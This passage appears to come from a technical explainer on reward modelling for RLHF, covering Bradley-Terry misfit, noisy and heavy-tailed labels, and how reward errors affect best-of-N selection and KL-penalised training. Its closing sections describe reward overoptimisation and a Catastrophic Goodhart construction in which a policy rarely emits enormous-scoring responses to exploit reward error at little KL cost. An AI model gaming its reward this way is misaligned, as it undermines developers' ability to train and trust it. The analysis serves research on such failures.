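Condorcet's cycle, in which two-thirds of labellers prefer a to b, two-thirds prefer b to c and two-thirds prefer c to a, shows how embedding loss and agreement cost trade off. A network that distinguishes all three responses has no embedding loss, but it can do no better than score them equally, which gives an agreement cost of 0.057 per pair. A coarser network that gives a and c the same embedding has no agreement cost, because labellers split evenly between b and the merged response, but its embedding loss is 0.057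 per pair.

Dong and colleagues conclude that a richer representation can improve or worsen the fit. They prove a lower bound on the avoidable loss, one part of which shrinks as the representation becomes finer while another grows. In experiments on synthetic choices, joke ratings and sushi rankings, adding dimensions reduced embedding loss but raised agreement cost, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

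The lower bound applies only to rewards whose predictions are no more lopsided than the choice shares visible through the representation. With unlimited labels and no other limit on the scores, a finer representation that keeps everything in the coarser one can't raise the lowest achievable total error, because a network that can tell two responses apart can still score them equally. In the Condorcet example, that minimum stays at 0.057. A rise in the measured total must come from a restriction on the rewards, too little data or imperfect fitting. The split does show that a better network removes only one kind of error, since no representation can reveal which pitch the user meant if the text contains no clue.

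### When noise depends on the prompt

Labellers may judge some prompts more reliably than others, and comparisons alone can't separate the size of the noise from the scale of the scores, as the first section explained. Write the choice probability as

P(a preferred to b) = σ(s(x) × [q(x, a) − q(x, b)]),

where q is quality and s(x) is how sensitive labellers are to quality on prompt x. Labels on prompt x reveal only the product in the brackets of σ.

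Sun and colleagues find the same coupling across a whole set of responses. They assume that the quality of a language model's responses to a prompt is normally distributed, and calculate how often labels pick the better of two random responses. If sensitivity times the standard deviation of quality equals 1, 67.5% of labels are correct. Doubling either the sensitivity or the standard deviation raises this to 77.8%.

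Reward gaps on a factual question and on a request for a poem aren't comparable. For example, if a developer kept only training examples where the best response leads by at least 2 points, the filter would favour prompts that are easy to judge over prompts where the choice of response makes a large difference.

When labellers also differ in what they want, noise can change the order as well as the scale. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, half of users score a, b and c as 6, 1 and 4, and the other half as 3, 9 and 4, so the averages are 4.5, 5 and 4. If labellers compare all pairs equally often, a wins 53.6% of its comparisons and b wins 51.1%, so BT training puts a first. If everyone's sensitivity is halved, which makes the labels noisier without changing anyone's preferences, a wins 52.0% and b wins 53.4%. BT training then puts b first, and its ranking matches the order of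 the averages. This happens because smaller gaps put choices on the steeper part of the logistic curve, so strong preferences count for more.

### Comparing responses to different prompts

Developers normally ask labellers to compare two responses to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues argue that the Bradley-Terry model doesn't require this, and that comparing responses to different prompts should give more accurate labels.

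Their reasoning is that large differences in quality are easier to see. Two responses to the same prompt tend to be about equally good, while responses to different prompts differ further because some prompts get better answers than others. Their theorem says that, on average, labels across prompts are at least as accurate as labels within prompts, under these conditions:

- The distribution of quality has the same basic shape for every prompt, with one peak and symmetrical sides, and prompts differ only in its centre and width.
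- Labellers become more accurate as the quality difference grows, with each extra point helping less than the one before.

When quality has a single peak and a symmetric distribution, small differences between two responses to the same prompt are always more common than large ones. If one response instead comes from a better-answered prompt, its distribution is shifted, which can only increase the typical difference. This reasoning fails when quality has several peaks. Suppose responses to a maths problem are equally likely to be right, with a quality near 10, or wrong, with a quality near 0, and all responses to an essay prompt are near 5. A maths answer and an essay are always about 5 apart, whereas half of the maths pairs are about 10 apart.

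If labellers notice only differences above 6 and otherwise guess, they are right on 75% of maths pairs, 50% of essay pairs and 50% of mixed pairs, so comparing across prompts makes the labels worse. This result depends on breaking the condition on accuracy as well as the single-peak condition. Under BT with a sensitivity of 1, labellers would judge a difference of 5 correctly 99.3% of the time, and the mixed pairs would have the most accurate labels. If accuracy improves by less with each extra point, a theorem of George Pólya's about convex functions implies that the average error across two prompts never exceeds the mean of their separate errors, whatever the shape of the distributions. Sun and colleagues' theorem assumes a single peak, but its conclusion can hold without one.

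The assumption that each response has one true quality, on a scale shared by all prompts, is harder to drop. If a prompt asks about "pitch", and singers want an answer about musical notes while founders want one about presenting to investors, then no label is correct, and the theorem's count of correct labels is undefined.

Comparisons across prompts could also help separate noise from quality. Suppose labellers' impressions have normally distributed errors. Two factual answers have qualities of 1 and −1, each with an error of standard deviation 1, so labellers prefer the better one 92% of the time. They also prefer the better of two poems 92% of the time, which could mean a quality difference of 2 with an error of 1, or a difference of 6 with an error of 3. Comparing the better factual answer with a third poem of quality 0 would distinguish these cases, because labellers would prefer the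 answer 76% of the time if the error on poems is 1, and 62% if it is 3. This requires stable judgments about whether, for example, a tax explanation is better than a sonnet, and people may not be able to make them.

### Do predicted peaks follow human disagreement?

A distributional reward model outputs a spread of possible scores, so it could in principle show where quality has several peaks. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether one does in *Diffusion Reward Models*. Their model refines random noise into a score, as image generators refine noise into a picture. Repeated runs on one response therefore give a sample of scores, whose distribution may have any shape.

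They used the individual HelpSteer2 ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4. They sampled scores from the model, sorted them into the same five levels, and counted a prediction as multimodal if the samples fell into separate regions of the scale. They then grouped responses by how much the raters disagreed.

| Human ratings of the response | Multimodal predictions, helpfulness | Multimodal predictions, correctness |
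|---|---|---|
| At most 1 point apart | 37.6% | 37.6% |
| At least 2 points apart | 55.5% | 54.7% |
| Some low and some high | 63.2% | 62.0% |

The trend is clear and in the expected direction, but the model is weak at detecting divided opinion. People gave both low and high helpfulness ratings to 24% of all responses and, the table implies, to about 34% of those with a multimodal prediction. The model also predicts separate peaks for roughly 45% of all responses, while the human ratings form separate clusters for only 28%. A handful of ratings can miss a real cluster, which may explain some of that difference, but 37.6% is a high rate of multimodal predictions for responses on which people nearly agreed.

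Some of the peaks could well come from the method. By default, the model uses a technique called guidance to exaggerate the text's influence on each score by a factor of 7, which distorts the distribution that the model learned. Wang and colleagues chose this setting because it gave the best accuracy on a benchmark where only the ranking of responses matters. The number of refinement steps could also affect the peaks. More steps should follow the learned distribution more closely, yet going from 10 steps to 100 cut the benchmark score from 65.6 to 49.4. Sorting scores into five levels can also leave an empty level in the middle of a wide distribution by chance.

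None of this easily explains why multiple peaks are more common where people disagree, but a wider spread might. If the model's predictions are less certain for contested responses, its samples will cover more of the scale and be more likely to land in separate regions. The missing control is a model that can only produce one peak, put through the same sampling and sorting. If it showed the same trend, the original result would be evidence of wider spread rather than of multiple peaks.

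Wang and colleagues compared the predicted distributions directly with the human ones. For helpfulness, their model came closer on all three distance measures than a baseline that ignores the text and always predicts the overall distribution of ratings. For correctness, the baseline was closer on two of the three. Separate peaks in the predicted correctness ratings are also the hardest to attribute to differences in taste, because a model that can't determine whether a claim is true could reasonably predict peaks at both high and low scores.

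The model in this test learned from numerical ratings. Wang and colleagues also trained a version on preference pairs, which contain no ratings, so they gave every preferred response a target of 0.5 and every rejected one a target of −0.5. Whenever that version can't predict whether a response was preferred or rejected, its training targets have two peaks, even if every labeller feels the same way about the response.

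## What do heavy tails do to the fitted scores?

A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. With an exponential tail, doubling a threshold squares the probability of exceeding it, so if one value in a hundred exceeds 5, one in ten thousand exceeds 10. With the Cauchy distribution, the standard heavy-tailed example, doubling a threshold far from the centre only halves that probability. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades tails by an exponent θ, where the probability of a value beyond t shrinks like exp(−(t/K)^θ) and K sets the scale. Gaussian tails have θ = 2, exponential tails θ = 1, and heavy tails θ < 1. The Cauchy tail is heavier than any positive θ allows.

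Preference data and reward models can have heavy tails in three places:

- The noise in a labeller's judgement. Most errors are small, but now and then someone misreads the prompt or clicks the wrong button.
- An attribute of the responses, such as length or severity of harm, if a few responses are far more extreme than the rest.
- The error of the learned reward, which becomes important once a policy searches for responses with high scores.

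Bradley-Terry training underestimates large score gaps when the noise is heavy-tailed and overestimates them when labels are scarce. If a response has an extreme value on some attribute, a single wrong label on it can distort the whole reward.

### Upsets that stay common

A label is an upset if the labeller picks the response with the lower true score. The table shows how often upsets happen when the difference between the errors on the two responses is Gaussian, logistic or Cauchy. The Gaussian curve is scaled as in the first section, and the Cauchy difference has a scale of 1, so all three give nearly the same upset rate when the true scores differ by 1.

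| True gap | Upsets, Gaussian | Upsets, logistic (BT) | Upsets, Cauchy | Gap that BT fits to the Cauchy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% | 25% | 1.1 |
| 3 | 3.2% | 4.7% | 10.2% | 2.2 |
| 6 | 0.01% | 0.25% | 5.3% | 2.9 |
| 10 | under 0.0001% | 0.005% | 3.2% | 3.4 |
| 20 | under 0.0001% | under 0.0001% | 1.6% | 4.1 |

At a true gap of 6, BT predicts one upset in about 400 labels, while the Cauchy curve predicts one in 19. With plenty of labels that follow the Cauchy curve, a developer would see the better response win 94.7% of the time and fit a gap of log(0.947/0.053), or 2.9. For large gaps, the fitted gap is roughly log(π × true gap), so doubling the true gap adds only about 0.7. The fitted scores of a dangerous answer and a merely clumsy one can therefore be much closer together than their true scores.

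If labellers compare every pair equally often, this compression leaves the ranking intact, because a better response still has a higher chance of beating any given rival than a worse response does. With uneven comparisons, it can reverse the ranking. Suppose four responses a, b, m and c have true scores of 10, 9, 4.5 and 0, and labellers compare only a with c, b with m, and m with c. BT fits the gap between a and c as 3.4. It fits the gaps between b and m and between m and c as 2.6 each, which puts b 5.2 above c. The model reproduces all three win rates exactly but ranks b above a. Such reversals are plausible in real preference data, which are very sparse, though a network that pools similar responses would weaken the effect.

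This heavy-tailed noise passes a test for strong stochastic transitivity, since one increasing curve still links score gaps to choices. Checking whether odds multiply along a chain, as BT requires, does detect it. If a leads b by 3 and b leads c by 3, then under the Cauchy curve a beats b 89.8% of the time, and b beats c equally often. BT then predicts that c beats a 1.3% of the time, but labellers would choose c 5.3% of the time. In 400 labels comparing a with c, that is about 21 upsets instead of 5.

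### How often people get easy comparisons wrong

An early system built in a cruder version of the same idea. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes agents that learned from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. Its loss assumes that a person answers at random 10% of the time, on the grounds that people keep making mistakes however large the difference is. The chance of preferring the better clip is then

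0.9 × σ(reward gap) + 0.05,

so the upset rate never drops below 5%. At a gap of 6 it is 5.2%, almost the same as for Cauchy noise. The two differ further out, because at a gap of 20 the Cauchy rate has dropped to 1.6%. If labellers do behave this way, and training uses the ordinary BT loss without the extra term, no fitted gap can exceed log(0.95/0.05), or 2.9.

The 10% was chosen rather than measured, and later work on simulated labellers also chose its error rates. The simulated teachers in *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, follow the BT model and then flip their answer with a fixed probability. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) draws a comparable error parameter for each simulated user from between 0 and 0.2. Together with other variation between users, this gives error rates mostly between 15% and 40%, close to the 12–37% that Brown and colleagues observed in people.

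That human range is evidence that people make many errors, but it doesn't show a heavy tail. BT predicts an overall error rate of 12% if every pair has a gap of 2, and Cauchy noise predicts the same rate if every pair has a gap of 2.5. To tell the two apart, a developer would need separate error rates for easy and hard pairs. For human labels, then, the compression in the table remains a theoretical prediction.

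### Training with the wrong link function

Simulations can show what happens when a training method assumes the wrong curve. *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) trained two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, using 101 simulated judges who compared pairs of runs. Some judges followed the logistic curve. For others, the chance of preferring the better run rose linearly with the difference in total reward (return) until it reached 100%.

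Three of the methods assumed a logistic curve throughout. The first trained a reward model and then a policy, which is closest to how chatbots are usually trained. The second was an online version of DPO. The third, ZPG, changes the policy's parameters slightly at random, uses the votes to estimate how much better or worse the changed policy did, and updates the parameters in proportion. Sign-SZPO works like ZPG but uses only which policy won the vote, so it doesn't assume a curve. An evolution strategy, which keeps whichever version the judges prefer, doesn't assume one either. The table gives the average final return over 50 random seeds.

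| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic judges | HalfCheetah, straight-line judges | Hopper, logistic judges | Hopper, straight-line judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, then policy | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

ZPG and Sign-SZPO are the clearest comparison because they differ mainly in whether they use the assumed curve. ZPG lost 388 points on HalfCheetah and 248 on Hopper, while Sign-SZPO lost fewer than 50 on each, within the margin of error. Zhang and Ying explain that ZPG still moves in the right direction but takes steps of the wrong size.

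With the constants used for HalfCheetah, 75% of the straight-line judges prefer the better run when the returns differ by 500 points. Someone who assumed the logistic curve would infer a difference of 366 points. When the returns differ by 990 points, 99.5% of the judges prefer the better run, and the inferred difference would be 1,764. From 1,000 points upwards, every judge prefers the better run and the inferred difference is infinite.

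The experiment therefore tested the opposite of a heavy tail. The straight-line judges never make a mistake on a large enough difference, so the logistic curve stretches large differences, whereas a heavy tail would make it compress them. Besides creating the mismatch, the straight line made votes on close pairs less informative, because it is flatter than the logistic curve near zero. The evolution strategy assumes no curve, and it still lost 22% on Hopper.

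We also can't conclude much about reward models from these results. Returns from that method were so low even with the correct curve that they could hardly fall further, and the changes were within the margin of error. Zhang and Ying report large losses for it, and for DPO, in a small grid world. But a return difference of 2 there gave 88% agreement among logistic judges and only 54% among straight-line ones, so the straight-line judges' labels were also far noisier. On this evidence, a wrong link function can harm some learning methods, but these experiments don't show how large the harm would be for chatbots.

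### When every label agrees

Compression occurs only when there are enough labels for upsets to appear. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) analyses the opposite problem, which BT training has when there are few labels. If every label on a pair favours the same item, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, so no finite gap minimises it.

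The loss falls more slowly as the gap grows, though, because the size of its gradient with respect to the gap equals the predicted chance of an upset. That chance is 27% at a gap of 1 and 0.7% at a gap of 5. If training adjusted the gap directly by gradient descent with a step size of 1, the gap would reach about 4.6 after 100 steps and 9.2 after 10,000, so its final value depends on when training stops.

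The labels on a pair can be unanimous even when people's preferences are not. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that if 80% of people prefer a, a handful of labels may easily all be for a. This happens 51% of the time with three labels and 33% of the time with five. The correct score gap is 1.4, but fitting the unanimous labels on that pair alone gives an infinite gap. A pair with a single label is always unanimous, and most preference datasets have one label per pair. This is the only effect in this part of the theory whose starting condition human data certainly meet.

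Heavy-tailed noise doesn't prevent infinite fitted gaps. When the true gap is 6 and the noise is Cauchy, a panel of ten is unanimous 58% of the time. If each such pair were fitted separately, more than half would get an infinite gap, although the Bradley-Terry gap that matches the pooled win rate is 2.9.

In practice, reward scores stay finite because one network has to fit thousands of similar pairs, and because developers stop training early or penalise large scores. The MultiPref reward models, for example, gave the majority's choice a probability well below 1 even on pairs where no annotator had rejected it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues regard this underfitting as an important safeguard, which DPO loses because it doesn't train a separate reward model. Under DPO's loss, unanimous labels drive the rejected response's probability to zero however strong the KL penalty is.

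With this safeguard, the size of the fitted gap on a unanimous pair depends on the penalty the developer chooses. If the developer adds 0.01 times the squared gap to the loss, the best gap is 2.8. If the multiplier is 0.001, the best gap is 4.7. Neither number measures how much better the preferred response is. Some losses bound the gap by design, and they are discussed with the remedies.

### Two good responses and a bad one

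When raters almost all agree, a tiny change in the win rate also means a large change in score. Raising the win rate from 50% to 73% adds one point to the reward gap, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, worked out how this affects pairs that nobody compared.

In one example, a beats b about 99% of the time, and b beats c only 2% of the time. Two training runs learn slightly different win rates for a against b, and each implies a win rate for a against c.

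| Learned rate, a over b | Rate, b over c | Implied rate, a over c |
|---|---|---|
| 98.01% | 2% | 50% |
| 99% | 2% | 67% |
| 99.99% | 2% | 99.5% |

Two percentage points on one pair decide whether the model is indifferent between a and c or almost certain. (The paper prints 0.96 for the last case, but its own formula gives 0.995.)

In the example, response b is terrible, and both a and c beat it nearly every time. These comparisons give very little evidence about which of the two good responses is better, yet BT derives a precise answer from how rarely each loses to b. Developers collect many such comparisons when they pair a strong model's answers with a weak model's.

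Sampling error alone can distort the fitted scores. If a's true win rate over b is 98.01%, a hundred labels will include no wins for b 13% of the time, and will then look just like a sample from a pair with a true win rate of 99.99%.

Xu and Kankanhalli prove that every smooth, symmetric link function that rises from 0 to 1 has this sensitivity, and that it grows without limit as preferences approach unanimity. Its size depends on the function's tail. For the same change in the win rate of a over b, the implied win rate of a over c moves from 50% to 95% under Thurstone's Gaussian curve and from 53% to 99.99% under the Cauchy curve. A heavy-tailed link function would fit frequent upsets better but make this problem worse, because it needs an enormous score gap to produce a win rate of 99.99%.

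The implied rate is extremely sensitive only when win rates are extreme. By Xu and Kankanhalli's formula, it changes more than twice as fast as the rate for a over b in about 7% of all possible combinations of the two known rates, and more than ten times as fast in 0.3%. Each combination counts equally in these percentages, so they don't estimate how often the problem arises in a dataset. If people choose wrongly at least 5% of the time, no true win rate exceeds 95%, and the implied rate can change at most 5.3 times as fast. The human error that compresses large gaps would then also make the model more stable. Xu and Kankanhalli describe a similar trade-off between representing strong preferences and staying robust.

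They also tested the prediction by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. In every dataset, the first animal beat the second 99% of the time. The second animal's win rate over the third varied across datasets from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 points, and no example compared the first with the third. After training, they asked the model each question 200 times.

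The model's preferences did swing from near 0 to near 1 after fairly small changes in the data. But some of the large swings came where the theory predicts little sensitivity. The paper tentatively attributes these to the model's existing biases and to training difficulties. The steps between datasets were also too coarse for a close test, because BT predicts that the first animal's win rate over the third jumps from 0 to 84% between the first two datasets and changes slowly after that. The mathematical result is sound and the experiment partly supports it, but neither involves human labels.

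### One wrong label on an extreme pair

Heavy tails in an attribute do their damage through the gradient of the loss. Suppose the reward is a weight w times an attribute of the response, and let d be the attribute of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The loss on the label is −log σ(wd), and gradient descent changes w in proportion to

σ(−wd) × d.

The first factor is the probability that the model assigned to the choice the labeller didn't make, so it can't exceed 1. The second factor, d, has no limit. When a labeller makes a mistake on a pair with an extreme difference, the first factor is close to 1 and the second is very large.

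Take severity of harm as the attribute and let the reward fall by w for each point of severity. In 1,000 ordinary pairs, the responses are one point apart and 73.1% of labellers choose the milder one, which corresponds to a weight of 1. Now add one pair whose responses are 100 points apart, on which somebody clicks the wrong button. Training settles where the pull of the ordinary labels balances the pull of the mistake:

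1,000 × (0.731 − σ(w)) = 100.

That gives σ(w) = 0.631 and a weight of 0.54. One label in 1,001 has cut the penalty for harm almost in half.

| Severity difference on the mislabelled pair | Fitted weight | Predicted share choosing the milder response, ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 72% |
| 50 | 0.76 | 68% |
| 100 | 0.54 | 63% |
| 200 | 0.12 | 53% |
| 500 | about 0 | 50% |

Correct labels on other extreme pairs don't fix this. Adding nineteen more pairs that are 100 points apart, all labelled correctly, leaves the weight at 0.54. The model already predicts those labels with near certainty, so their gradient is practically zero.

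Labellers who followed BT with a weight of 1 would almost never make this mistake, since its probability would be e^(−100). The damage occurs only when an attribute takes extreme values and labellers still make errors at large gaps. At a gap of 100, Cauchy noise causes such errors in 0.3% of labels, and answering at random 10% of the time causes them in 5%.

This calculation assumes a linear reward with one attribute. The same gradient formula applies to the final layer of a real reward model, which is also linear, but language models usually rescale their internal features, and this keeps any single difference from becoming enormous. A large network can also learn an unusual pair as an exception without changing its other scores. The risk is greater for simple models with hand-made features such as word count.

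Neither Xu and Kankanhalli nor Zhang and Ying measured whether attributes in preference data have heavy tails. Zhang, Li and colleagues cite work on heavy-tailed reward-model scores, but those scores are outputs of a trained network, and a heavy tail in them doesn't establish one in the responses' attributes. Length is easy to check by counting words. Strictly speaking, it can't have a heavy tail in a dataset with a maximum response length, but a few responses may still be fifty times as long as the typical one, and that ratio is what matters for the gradient.

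Severity of harm is much harder to quantify, because someone first has to decide how many times worse a recipe for nerve gas is than an insult. Preference labels can't be used to estimate that ratio, since nearly everyone may prefer a polite refusal to either one.

The most extreme responses may also be missing from the data. If one response in 100,000 is catastrophic, a dataset of 50,000 pairs has a 37% chance of containing none. The reward model then has to extrapolate from milder responses.

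## How much does the misfit matter once a model is trained on the reward?

Developers use a reward model in two main ways. They can sample several responses to a prompt and keep the highest-scoring one, or they can train the policy to earn high scores under a KL penalty. Selection depends only on the order of the scores, so it can work even when the gaps between scores are very wrong. Training under a KL penalty also depends on the size of those gaps, so errors in them can do harm even when the order is right.

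### When only the order counts

Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Doubling every score, or applying any other strictly increasing function, does not change which response is kept. Sun and colleagues base their defence of BT reward models on this fact. Their criterion, order consistency, requires only that the learned reward be some increasing function of the true one. They compare this with classification, where people use neural networks because they are accurate, even though their predicted probabilities are overconfident.

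Order consistency needs a much weaker assumption about labellers than BT does. The chance that a labeller picks the better response only has to lie between 50% and 100% and rise with the true difference in quality. Logistic, Gaussian and Cauchy curves all qualify. Sun and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, a reward model that agrees with enough of the labels also agrees with the true order on most pairs.

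The guarantee requires more accuracy than real preference data allows. Under the paper's formula, it beats a coin toss only if the reward model agrees with more than 98% of labels. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time, and at that rate no reward model could match more than 84% of individual labels. The definition also assumes that a true order exists. When labellers disagree, BT training ranks responses by Borda count, and whether that is the right order depends on whose preferences the developer wants to serve.

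### A classifier in place of the formula

The BT formula is optional if only the order of the responses matters. Sun and colleagues propose splitting each pair into two examples, with the preferred response labeled "won" and the rejected one "lost". An ordinary classifier learns to predict the label from the prompt and response, and its log odds serve as the reward. Because each example contains only one response, any standard classification method works, including decision trees.

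A classifier still ranks responses by Borda count if labellers compare all the responses to a prompt equally often, because a response's chance of being marked "won" is then its Borda count. In the earlier example with two camps, the Borda counts were 0.6 for a, 0.7 for b and 0.2 for c. A perfect classifier would score them 0.41, 0.85 and −1.39, in the same order as the BT fit but with somewhat different gaps. Switching to a classifier can therefore change how well the reward model learns from limited labels, but when labels are plentiful, the same camp's preferences prevail.

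Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs. They varied the language model (six versions of Gemma and Llama 3), the prompts (Anthropic's helpful and harmless datasets), how responses were chosen, the noise in the labels and the number of labels. In each setting they trained three reward models: a small neural network with the BT loss, the same kind of network as a classifier, and a classifier made of decision trees. An existing reward model supplied the labels in place of people, with logistic errors. They then took the response that each new model scored highest out of 500 and scored it with the existing model.

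With 40,000 labels, BT did better when fewer than about 10% of labels were wrong. As the error rate rose towards 38%, the classifiers' performance fell less than BT's. At a moderate noise level, the classifiers also did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 labels. Where researchers have measured people's error rates, they are mostly above 10%, in the range that favours classifiers.

These results don't measure the effect of misspecification, because the simulated labellers followed the BT model exactly. The classifiers still did better in many of the comparisons, so their advantage must come from learning more efficiently from noisy data. The test also used only best-of-N selection, which isn't affected by the size of the gaps between rewards.

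The same runs tested the proposal to have labellers compare responses to different prompts. Reward models trained on these comparisons picked better responses than those trained on same-prompt pairs. The gain was large when each same-prompt pair consisted of two middling responses out of ten, and smaller when it consisted of the best and the worst. But the simulated labellers had a score for every response, so they did not face the difficulty people may have with such comparisons.

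### Does the majority's favourite come first?

Borda ranking can put the majority's favourite second, as the two-camp example showed. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that this seldom happens in practice, because developers usually pay for only one label per pair. They prove that if every pair of responses to a prompt has exactly one label, BT training gives the top rank to any response that beats all the others. If the labels form a complete ranking, BT training reproduces it. With one label per pair, the recorded share for each pair is either 0 or 1, so a response's Borda count depends only on its number of wins.

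In this theorem, each pair has only one label, so the "majority" preference is a single labeller's choice. Consider the two-camp example, where 60% of labellers rank the responses a, b, c and 40% rank them b, c, a. If a different random labeller judges each pair, a wins both its comparisons 36% of the time, b wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 24% of the time. BT training on those three labels would put b first more often than a.

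If one labeller judges all three pairs, a comes first 60% of the time. But a reward model doesn't fit each prompt separately. A network that treats many such prompts alike learns the average win rates, and those put b first again. The theorem therefore explains why BT's ranking agrees with the labels on a single prompt. Xiao and colleagues claim more than this when they use it to explain why the method works so well.

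They also prove that if a developer collects several labels per pair and replaces them with the majority's choice, BT training ranks responses by how many rivals each one beats by majority. Voting theorists call this the Copeland rule. In the example, a beats two rivals, b beats one and c beats none, so a comes first.

But majority votes also inflate the gaps between reward scores, as the section on safety labels showed, so a developer who uses them may get a model that ranks responses more accurately but is less accurate about how much better one response is than another.

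### Where the size of the gap counts

Recall from the derivation of DPO that the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β weights each response's starting probability by exp(reward/β). The odds between two responses are therefore

odds under the starting model × exp(reward gap/β).

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either response and 60% of labellers prefer the first. BT fits a reward gap of log 1.5, or 0.41. At β = 0.1, training raises the odds of the first response to 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, so the policy writes it 98% of the time. The table shows how often the trained policy writes the response that more labellers prefer.

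| Labellers who prefer it | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | over 99.99% |

This amplification doesn't require a misfit, since BT reproduces a single 60–40 split exactly, but overstated gaps increase it. With labels from panels of five, the policy at β = 0.1 would write the less popular response about once in 2,100 replies, compared with once in 59 with individual labels.

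At β = 1, the policy reproduces the labellers' split. Xiao and colleagues propose this as a goal called preference matching, under which a chatbot should give an answer 40% of the time if 40% of people prefer it. They prove that a single distribution can match the split on every pair only if the labels follow the BT model. Matching seems reasonable for questions of taste, but it is a poor goal when the minority is wrong. If 2% of labellers prefer a dangerous answer because they misread it, the chatbot should not give that answer in 2% of its replies.

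Best-of-N sampling also amplifies small majorities. When two responses are equally likely to be sampled, best-of-6 picks the higher-scoring one 98% of the time, about as often as the policy with β = 0.1 does on a 60–40 split. Best-of-6 would do the same on a 51–49 split, because it uses only the order of the scores and ignores the gap between them.

If BT training gets every gap wrong by the same factor, the developer can correct this by changing β, since doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving β. Uneven errors are harder to fix. In the first section's example, labellers were twice as noisy about poems as about arithmetic, so the same difference in quality produced a gap of 1 on a poem and 2 on an arithmetic problem. At β = 0.5, the policy would write the better poem 88% of the time and the better arithmetic answer 98% of the time, and no single β would make the two rates equal.

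Heavy-tailed label noise also distorts score gaps unevenly. When the noise follows a Cauchy distribution, BT turns a true gap of 20 into a fitted gap of 4.1. Suppose the starting model writes a dangerous answer 1% of the time, and an acceptable answer scores 20 points higher. At β = 1, a policy trained on the true scores would write the dangerous answer about once in 48 billion replies, while one trained on the compressed gap would write it about once in 6,000. At β = 0.1, both policies would almost never write it, so the compression matters most for developers who keep the policy close to the starting model.

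In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds*, Zhang and colleagues changed the scale of a reward without changing how it ranked responses. They trained a small reward model on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, raised the absolute value of each reward to the power of 1, 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign, and used the transformed rewards to train a policy with 1.5 billion parameters. At the power of 8, a reward of 0.5 becomes 0.004 and a reward of 2 becomes 256. They scored the results with a stronger reward model that was not used in training.

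In training on the transformed rewards with a KL penalty, the training reward kept rising as the policy moved away from the starting model, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. So order consistency is not enough to make a reward safe for this kind of training. But Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout, so the transformation may also have weakened the penalty relative to the largest rewards. The distortion is artificial, and it is the opposite of the compression that heavy-tailed label noise causes.

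### Perfect comparisons without a scale

Comparisons leave out some information about scale even if labellers never make a mistake. Suppose a model can either answer a problem at once or check its work and go back when something looks wrong. On 80% of problems, the quick answer is slightly better because it is shorter, with a quality of 10 against 9 for the checked answer. On the other 20%, it is wrong, with a quality of 0 against 9.

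Checking gives better answers on average, with a mean quality of 9 against 8 for answering quickly. But labellers who always pick the better answer will choose the quick one 80% of the time, and their labels don't record that its rare losses are nine times as large as its usual wins. If the model can't tell in advance which kind of problem it has, it must adopt one habit for all of them, and training on these labels will favour the quick answer. More labels won't help, because each label already identifies the better answer correctly. This puts robust habits at a disadvantage, since they are often slightly worse on most prompts and much better on a few.

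Noise in the labels would help here. If labellers followed the BT model, they would choose the quick answer 73% of the time on the easy problems and almost never on the hard ones. With enough labels, BT training would recover the true gaps of 1 on the easy problems and 9 on the hard ones, and the average reward would correctly favour checking by one point. With perfect labels, the fitted gap is the same size on every problem and depends only on how the developer limits the scores. If that size is 2.8, the average reward favours the quick answer by 1.7 points.

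Best-of-N sampling avoids this problem as long as the samples include both kinds of answer. The reward model ranks the two correctly on every problem, so the quick answer is selected when it is better and the checked one otherwise. Selection depends only on the order of answers within each prompt. The relative size of gains and losses matters when a policy has to trade a gain on one prompt against a loss on another.

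### How a heavy-tailed error defeats the KL penalty

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes the worst case for training on a flawed reward. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. The paper treats the measured reward of a response as its true quality plus an error, and examines whether a KL penalty can keep a policy from exploiting the error.

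If the measured reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, the answer is no. The proof constructs a policy that behaves normally nearly all the time and occasionally writes a response with an enormous score:

1. Pick a high threshold t. Let the new policy write responses that score above t with a total probability of c/t, for some fixed number c. Keep the relative probabilities of all the responses above t as they were, and do the same below t.
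2. A share of at least c/t of the responses now scores above t, which raises the average reward by about c or more.
3. The KL cost is at most about (c/t) × log(1/q), where q is the starting model's chance of scoring above t.
4. With a heavy tail, q shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so log(1/q) grows more slowly than t. The cost therefore falls towards zero as t rises.
5. Since c can be any number, some policy earns any reward one likes at as small a KL cost as one likes.

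The table gives the KL cost of raising the average reward by about 10 or more in this way, for three kinds of tail.

| Threshold t | Share of responses above t | Heavy tail, q = 1/t³ | Exponential tail, q = e^(−t) | Gaussian tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
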